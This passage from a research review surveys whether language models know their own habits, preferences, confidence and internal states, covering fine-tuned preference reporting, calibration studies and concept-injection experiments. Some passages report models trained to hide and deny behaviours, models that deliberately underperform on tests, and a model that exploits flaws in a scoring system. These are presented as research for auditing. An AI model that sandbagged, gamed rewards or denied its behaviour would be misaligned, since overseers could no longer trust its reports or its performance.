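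The insecure-code model also usually did not identify its most harmful responses as its own. Given one of its own responses and an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when the response was mostly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A change of character cannot fully explain these results unless the new character also lies about itself or misjudges itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training changes harmful behaviour without much affecting self-description. Their preliminary analysis found that separate directions in the activations represented harmful behaviour and self-description, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk.

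In Bozoukov and colleagues' experiment, a related Qwen model usually reported correctly that its code was insecure. A model may therefore be able to describe the narrow habit in its training examples but not the broader habit that develops from it.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Words like "risky" and "insecure" name familiar ideas, so a push towards one idea could be enough to produce a correct answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models habits that were much harder to sum up. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional decision-makers. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. Each character picked the option with the higher total:

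U = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where each w is a weight and each a is the value of an attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The weights never appeared in the training examples.

To see how choices reveal the weights, suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, giving size a weight of −40 and quiet a weight of 80.

| Condo | Size | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −36 + 24 = −12 |
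| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −8 + 40 = 32 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | −32 + 48 = 16 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4 + 40 = 36 |

Macbeth chooses B over A, which might only mean that he likes quiet. But he also chooses D over C, although D is smaller and slightly noisier. Only a negative weight on size fits both choices, so he must dislike space. With enough choices, a statistical method called logistic regression can estimate how much each attribute matters.

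Someone relying on common sense would guess that Macbeth wants a large, quiet condo, and would be wrong about the size. Such guesses fail on average because the researchers were as likely to pick a negative weight as a positive one. If g is the guess for an attribute and w is its random weight, then

average of g × w = g × average of w = g × 0 = 0

Common-sense guesses should therefore not correlate with the weights across many characters. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models, which had not seen the choices. These models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

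The researchers estimated the weights each trained model used from 5,000 new choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to imagine making a choice as each character and to report only the weights. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. They then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they cite for people is about 0.80.

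This second round of training also helped with new characters for whom the models had never learned random weights, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But common sense could contribute here, because it probably shapes both what a model chooses for an unfamiliar character and what it says about that choice.

Pushing a model towards one topic would not let it report 500 unrelated weights. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices could have created a separate tendency to give accurate descriptions. The model might have stored the fact that Macbeth wants a small condo, then retrieved it without consulting the process that makes his choices. It could then report this fact about Macbeth without having a self-model. Singh and colleagues add that the models have an advantage only over an outsider who cannot see their choices. Anyone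 with enough of their choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did.

### From choosing to reporting

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside models to find out whether the choices and the reports have a common cause. They trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices and compared three sets of weights: the target weights p, the weights p̂ that the model's choices implied, and the weights p̃ that it reported. The correlation between p̂ and p measures how well the model learned the preferences. The correlation between p̂ and p̃ measures how faithfully it reported its own choices. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the results were:

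| Training steps | Choices matched target | Reports matched choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report why, like the children who could do something before they could explain it. It became able to report without ever training on reports. Karmiloff-Smith thought that practice alone would not make a skill explicit, but more training on choices was enough for this model. The result does not show that such progress is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues chose the training settings from 15 combinations, partly for their faithful reports.

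Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices. Such a model might tend to choose small condos for Macbeth but report that he valued space. If a model knew nothing about its preferences, the correlation would be about zero, so a clearly negative correlation suggests that some information reached the reports in a misleading form. Atkinson and colleagues do not have a firm explanation.

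Where the preferences are located in the network seems to matter. When the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another, the model with faithful reports lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the same model had at step 1,000. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences after ordinary training gave much more faithful reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers gave scores around zero or below, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights.

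Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the network already has machinery for putting preferences into words, and that this machinery can only use information from earlier layers. A preference stored in a late layer could still influence the choice between A and B, but would arrive too late for the report. They found a similar early location in a faithful 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, although its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

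They also tried to identify faithful reports without reading them. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of one new character. One adapter in each pair sat on top of the step-1,000 model and gave unfaithful reports, while the other sat on top of the step-3,000 model and gave faithful ones. A method called attribution patching estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. This produced two lists of scores, a and b, whose similarity is

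cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if both tasks rely on the parts in the same proportions and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful adapters, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. In the unfaithful ones, layer 38 was the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was for choosing.

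The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the adapter performed the other. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their effect. This makes it less likely that the model stores one record for choosing and an entirely separate description for reporting. Both tasks could still use a single stored fact about the character.

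In this comparison, all the faithful adapters were attached to a model with more training, which might have increased the similarity for other reasons. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the step-1,000 model, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only about 0.20, with an error range that extended almost to zero. Faithful and unfaithful adapters also had overlapping scores, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is faithful.

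### Training models to report what they learned

Developers would like models to report habits that nobody knows about. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of these versions, made it describe its own behaviour. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. Finally, they added the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

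One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained to deny. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, though it could make ten guesses per model. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. In a separate test on Qwen3 models, with behaviours similar to those in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion.

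The adapter also made models report things they did not do. Its reports mentioned underperforming 33% of the time in two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but also 15.8% of the time in comparable models that did not. Another test used a model that had learned dozens of habits that exploited flaws in an automatic scoring system. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, up from 2, but it never said that its overall aim was to get high scores.

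Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests the information was easy to reach. But the adapter may rely partly on how a model differs from the one the adapter was trained on. It reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them afterwards, but in 8–10% when they had been present from the start.

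The adapter was trained on many changes to a network, each paired with a correct description, so it could be interpreting a new change much as a trained doctor reads a new scan. That would not be privileged access, and Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, compared adapters with an outsider that could read the same activations. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and measured whether each had become safer or riskier in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained a standard introspection adapter, an improved version and a simple probe to classify the change. The table gives average scores out of 100:

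| Test | Probe | Standard adapter | Improved adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar areas | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new areas | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new areas | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models' own answers scored between 13 and 15, worse than random guessing. The adapters raised the scores greatly, but the probe did about as well as the standard adapter. An adapter can also write a detailed account of the change, which the probe cannot do because it only chooses between fixed labels. Even a detailed account may not require a model to describe itself, since *Imprint Reader* (2026) trains an external reader to describe changes in a model's behaviour from the changes in its weights.

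## Whether language models know when they will succeed or fail

A model that can describe its habits may still be unable to predict whether it will get the next task right. Researchers have tested this by asking models how confident they are, giving them decisions that depend on confidence, and looking for confidence in their activations. Most models can predict better than chance which tasks they will get right, but they usually overestimate how often they will succeed.

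### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model states its confidence before each of ten tasks, then attempts them all:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies, so it succeeds on about 90% of the tasks where its confidence is 90%. This model is badly overconfident, because its average confidence was 89% but it got four of the ten tasks right.

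It is still very good at discrimination, because it was more confident about the tasks it got right than about nearly all the others. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a success with a failure, and the order is wrong in only one of them (tasks 4 and 5), so

AUROC = 23/24 ≈ 0.96

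Random forecasts would have an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting 49 percentage points from every forecast would make the average correct and leave the AUROC unchanged. A model that forecast 40% every time would also have the correct average, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Epley and Dunning distinguished bias from discrimination in people's forecasts for the same reason.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.44. It would have scored 0.25 by forecasting a 50% chance of success every time, so its excellent ranking did not make up for its overconfidence.

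### Which answers are right, and which questions the model can answer

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct. This match, called calibration, became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Models trained with reinforcement learning to be more helpful and harmless also looked poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads out the probabilities, largely fixed this.

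The researchers then had models judge their own answers. A model answered a question, read its answer in a new prompt, and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" was called P(True). When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. But models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because whatever misled a model when it answered misled it again when it checked. Models judged short answers better after seeing several other answers they had given to the same question. An outsider could also use disagreement among those answers as a sign of uncertainty.

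As Kadavath and colleagues point out, whether an answer is true is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote the answer. They therefore also trained models to look at a question alone and predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, a model gave 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data labelled the question as known 20 times and unknown 10 times. The largest model then predicted its success on new trivia questions well, and partly on other tasks:

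| Type of question | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The trivia-trained model's predictions on stories were worse than a constant prediction of 50%, because it gave nearly every story a low chance of success. Learning to rank trivia questions had not enabled it to estimate its ability on other tasks.

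Even if P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, is accurate, it might only measure how hard a question is in general. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's, so most of what the models had learned about their own knowledge seems to have applied to the other model as well.

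### Forecasting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports forecasts from models that the researchers had not trained to forecast. The models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off written reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before estimating. Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they tended to give higher estimates for tasks they solved than for tasks they failed. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose only among Anthropic's Claude models, not among Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's GPT models.

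Overconfidence can be expensive even for a model that ranks tasks well. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. If p is its chance of success, its expected profit is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it should accept whenever p is above one half. The model in the table of ten tasks would accept all of them and lose $2. If it took only the first five, it would earn $3, with no improvement in its ranking.

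Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be choosy in this way. The researchers had selected tasks so that each model could solve about half, and by the fifth contract Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 also got feedback on its failures, but it hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and roughly broke even. All the models stayed overconfident to some degree. Their decisions were approximately rational given their stated forecasts, which suggests the forecasts reflect something the models act on.

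The third experiment followed ten models through long programming tasks, asking them after every step to forecast whether they would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step. The models that reasoned in writing did no better than the rest. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

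### Looking back on finished work

A model has more evidence about its performance after a task than before it, but may not use that evidence. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university news article, describes a study in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers had people and four chatbots identify hand-drawn sketches in a game like Pictionary. The most striking result came from Google's Gemini, which predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches but identified 0.93. Afterwards, it estimated that it had identified 14.40, which was further from its actual score than its prediction had been.

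ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches, about as many as people did, so a chatbot could play the game. Across the study's tasks, which also included trivia and predicting football results, people and chatbots were both overconfident at first. People became more realistic afterwards, while the chatbots tended to become more confident if they changed at all. The team collected its data over two years from several generations of chatbots, all now old.

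More recent coding agents also misjudge their finished work, though they don't always overrate it. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an online report, describes tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program and has to write its own version without seeing the code. The agents also estimated their scores out of 100. With the models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both agents overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its score by 7 points, and Claude Opus 5 underestimated its score by 11 to 15.

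Opus 5's underestimates of its scores don't necessarily mean that it judged its own work better. It averaged 96.8 on these tasks, so habitually guessing somewhere in the 80s would also produce underestimates. On one task where both newer models did badly, they estimated their scores at around 70, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5. They seem to have detected that something had gone wrong, but not how badly.

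### How long the work will take

Models are also poor at predicting how long they will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising text. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times too long, although their estimates did tend to be longer for tasks that took longer. The estimates of the other two models, both small and open-weight, were typically too short and had no significant relation to the actual times.

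To test whether the models were judging tasks by how hard they sounded, Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder was quicker. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two pairs. We would expect this if it relied on apparent difficulty, though some of the differences were tiny, and in one pair the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

Coding agents on longer tasks seem to start from a stock answer of about an hour and a half. On ProgramBench, the two agents in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* gave these estimates before starting:

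| Agent | Average estimate | Average actual time | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 0.24 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 0.19 |

The exponent b measures how much the estimate grows with the actual time T:

estimate ∝ Tᵇ

Claude's exponent of 0.24 means that when a task takes ten times as long, Claude's estimate grows only by a factor of 10^0.24 ≈ 1.7. With an exponent of 1, the estimate would also grow tenfold. Claude's average looks accurate mainly because its work happened to take about as long as the estimate it usually gives. On runs that took less than 25 minutes, Claude overestimated about as much as Codex did.

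The researchers also tested newer models on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of about 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 7. The errors were largest on short tasks, while some estimates for tasks lasting several hours were about right.

In another experiment, they asked both models how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". This amounts to a generic-subject control. Both models' estimates for themselves were only slightly shorter than their estimates for AI agents in general, and about a quarter as long as their estimates for a human expert. The models apparently apply a general estimate for AI agents to themselves, as Blandfort and Pawar found for other kinds of behaviour.

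These failures are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the others, because a model cannot observe its own speed. The same reply may take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Agents with access to a clock almost always reported correctly how long they had worked. Without a clock, they did well when their session contained timestamps, but their errors doubled when the researchers gave them a transcript with the timestamps removed. The transcript's length alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual time, so an outsider could have made a good estimate by counting words.

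### Answering or handing over

A model's confidence ratings may only imitate how people talk. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts tests designed for animals, which cannot rate their confidence but can decline a trial that seems too hard.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. It first sees how the teammate was marked on earlier questions, which shows how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already asked each model all the questions directly, so he knew which ones it should hand over. He tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on science and general knowledge, using both multiple-choice and short-answer questions for each subject.

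A model could do well by handing over questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between answering a question and having got it right before was significant for many models but never higher than 0.3.

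This measure may underestimate the models, because a model can be confident and wrong. A more sensitive measure is the model's uncertainty the first time, calculated as the entropy of its probabilities for the options. The correlation between this entropy and the model's decisions to hand over reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures. The model cannot use these probabilities while deciding, because they come from the network's last layer, but a signal earlier in the network may carry similar information.

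Models often relied on the wrong clues. Several were more likely to hand a question to their teammate if it had a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those questions. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted handing over were signs that the model would do well. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did better than either the model or the teammate would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

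Some models were also generally reluctant to hand questions over, even to a teammate who was always right. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, GPT-5 most of all. A model may therefore have useful information about its own ignorance but act on that information only when its doubt is far higher than it should need to be.

### Guessing when ignorant

Current models seem to differ enormously in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

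wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

so it leaves out the questions a model gets right. The lowest rates on the firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% each.

A model can have a low rate without much self-knowledge, since one that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, answers 1 wrongly and declines 29 has a rate of about 3% (1 of 30). Another that answers 10 correctly, answers 4 wrongly and declines 86 has a rate of about 4% (4 of 90). To see which better recognises the limits of its knowledge, we would have to make both models answer the questions they declined and count how many they got right.

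Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model, probably guesses much more readily than the two Google models. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines or partly answers about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 12/21, or 57%. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models' net scores were only slightly above zero in November 2025, and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Much of the improvement must come from greater knowledge, since a model that answers 79% of the questions correctly has fewer chances to guess.

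### Avoiding one's own earlier answer

A person can be sure that she knows a word without being able to recall it. Knowing whether one can answer is therefore different from knowing what one's answer will be. Ackerman tested language models for the second ability with the Second Chance Game. He gives a model a multiple-choice or short-answer question it has answered before, without showing its earlier answer. He then tells the model that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said.

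Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured how often this happened by telling them that their response had been lost and asking them to choose again. If n is the rate of change after this neutral message and c is the rate after the model hears that it was wrong, its score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 52% after the other message scores (0.52 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.4. A model that always changes its answers after the other message scores 1. Several models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

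A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. These three models tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second. An earlier report on the experiment, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4o did this in 43.5% of its changes on science questions and 73.1% on factual ones. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%.

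The models were more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it at first. This would be surprising if they were predicting their original answers and avoiding them, because the answers they were surest of should be the easiest to predict. Ackerman concludes that if the models simulate themselves at all, they do so differently from people. A weak tendency to avoid whichever answer the model currently favours would explain the pattern, since it would change only close decisions. The model would have to work out which answer it favours, but would not have to represent it as the one it gave before. Telling the model that another student's answer was wrong, and checking whether it avoids the same option, would help distinguish these explanations.

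### A signal of being on the right track

Ackerman infers an internal confidence signal from the models' decisions. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looks for one directly in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. The paper tests whether a language model keeps a similar estimate of how well its current approach is going.

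They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. At some point it works out the rule. In the next paragraph, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule:

v = average activations after − average activations before

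The result, v, is a direction in the activations, and a high value means the activations point along it. The direction still distinguished text before success from text after success, with an AUROC above 0.95, on rules that were not used to find it.

The direction also tracked the model's confidence on competition mathematics. After the model attempted a problem, the researchers asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The value along this direction just before the model replied separated the problems it was confident about from the others with an AUROC above 0.75. During problem solving, the value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually".

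Jiang and colleagues then pushed the activations along this direction. Pushing towards high value made the model backtrack less and say more often that it would reach the right answer. Pushing towards low value did the reverse. The push was not just making the model agreeable, because high value made it say "yes" less often when asked whether its answer would be incorrect. In programming tasks, the model wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments when pushed towards high value, and added long, rambling explanations when pushed towards low value.

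A model gives a confidence rating only when someone asks for it, and might make it up on the spot. Researchers can read the value direction throughout a task, and pushing the model along that direction changes both its stated chance of success and whether it carries on. In Qwen3-8B, stated confidence therefore appears to share a cause with the decision to persist. By contrast, many of Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors changed how much risk-taking a model reported without changing how much risk it took.

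The signal can still be wrong. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and the signal then rose at that word even in ordinary sentences. When asked to use that word in the names of functions and variables, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident in their code. The signal was also better at detecting shuffled lines of code than subtle bugs. It measures how well things seem to be going, so developers who used it to monitor a model would still have to check the model's work.

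Most of the evidence comes from one fairly small model, and another way of constructing the direction might give different results. It is also unclear how much the signal is about the model itself. The value was higher for correct code than for faulty code even when the model had not written the code and the researchers had inserted it into the assistant's turn. But the training on favourite words did not raise the value in the same way when those words appeared in the user's turn. The signal therefore seems to track how well the Assistant is doing, regardless of who wrote the Assistant's text. It may be closer to the unease of Conway-Smith's student, who slows down when she sees a triangle, than to her classmate's belief that she herself confuses sine and cosine when she hurries.

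## Whether accurate self-reports amount to introspection

Qwen3-8B's stated confidence depends partly on an internal signal, but researchers disagree about whether that makes such a report introspection. The loosest standard requires only that the report be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. A stricter one also requires the model to report its state more accurately than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. The strictest requires a separate process that monitors the model's other computations. A model that reports its own sampling temperature is a useful test case for all three standards.

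### Reporting the temperature

If the model gives a token probability p, sampling at temperature T uses a probability proportional to p^(1/T). In the Bergen example, the model gave "It" a probability of 0.6 and "Bergen" 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "It" becomes

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

and at 1.5 it is about 0.57, so unlikely words get more of a chance. The network computes its probabilities before this adjustment. The temperature therefore leaves a trace only in the words that sampling picks.

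Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence's style, which in turn affected the report.

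They do not count Gemini Pro 1.5's account of how it wrote a poem as introspection. The model listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. It was probably imitating how human writers describe their work, so its account had no relevant causal connection to how it wrote the poem.

Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often models report their temperature correctly. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or a sentence with neither label. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

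The researchers then had each model judge sentences by all four models. Models judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and neither did better than guessing. The temperature may influence the report somewhat, as the loosest standard requires, but too little to make the report reliable.

Song and colleagues also think that standard is too loose. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever caused it, but she has not introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider who could study every activation might eventually find out almost anything about the model.

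A model could in principle meet this standard for temperature, because it can compute the probability it assigned to each of its own words. G. and Lindsey found that a base model's next-word predictions became more certain over the course of a text sampled at low temperature, and less certain at high temperature. But the models that Song and colleagues tested did not seem to use such information in their reports.

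Singh and colleagues argue that even a model that reported on itself more accurately than any outsider could might not be introspecting in the strong sense, because even its ordinary answers depend on its activations. They require a second-order process, a computation whose input represents another of the system's computations. In people, such processes can vary independently of the ones they represent. Two people may answer equally many questions correctly but differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, and disturbing areas at the front of the brain can impair confidence judgements without affecting the answers. The temperature report fails this standard because the model judges its own sentence as it would anyone else's.

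### Injecting a concept

Lindsey wanted to test for introspection that does not depend on a model reading its own words. He put a known concept directly into the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations a after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

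He then used v as a steering vector, adding it to the activations at one layer at various strengths.

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A reply counted as a success only if the model wrote that it had noticed a thought before it named the right word. If the word came first, the injection might have made the model write it ("bread", for example), and the model might then have inferred the injection from its own text.

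Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 out of 100.

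Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the model say yes more often to questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" They did not. The model may also have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the injected concept, so he told it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. It still detected an injection in 9 of 50 trials. But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model appeared to recognise the injection in just 2 of 50 replies.

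Lindsey's definition of introspection has four conditions. The report must accurately describe a state of the model, the state must cause the report, and that influence must not depend on the model reading words it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just be affected by it. The temperature report fails the third condition. The fourth is close to what Singh and colleagues require, and Lindsey says his experiments support it only indirectly.

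### Noticing something without knowing what

Naming the injected word is the less impressive part of the task. An injection of "bread" pushes a model to write about bread whether or not it has noticed anything, as Lindsey acknowledges. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, therefore scored noticing and naming separately. They injected 821 words into two large open-weight models:

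| Model | Noticed an injection, at the best layer | Named the right word, at the best layer | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

In a smaller number of trials without an injection, neither model claimed to notice anything. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear connection to the injected word. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while its right ones came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen noticed it about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right word much less often.

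The models therefore seem to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and the injection sometimes pushes them to the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people fill in explanations for themselves. This pattern also resembles the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, in which people knew they had pressed the wrong key without knowing which key was right.

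Some of Qwen's apparent detection of injections was a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the layers where it did distinguish the two, a strong injection made it say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it said yes to either of these, so there is still some evidence of detection.

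### Altered activations or odd text?

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues questioned whether models were specifically detecting changes to their activations. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and filled the prompt with statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi". When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But the models also labelled some of the strange prompts as injections.

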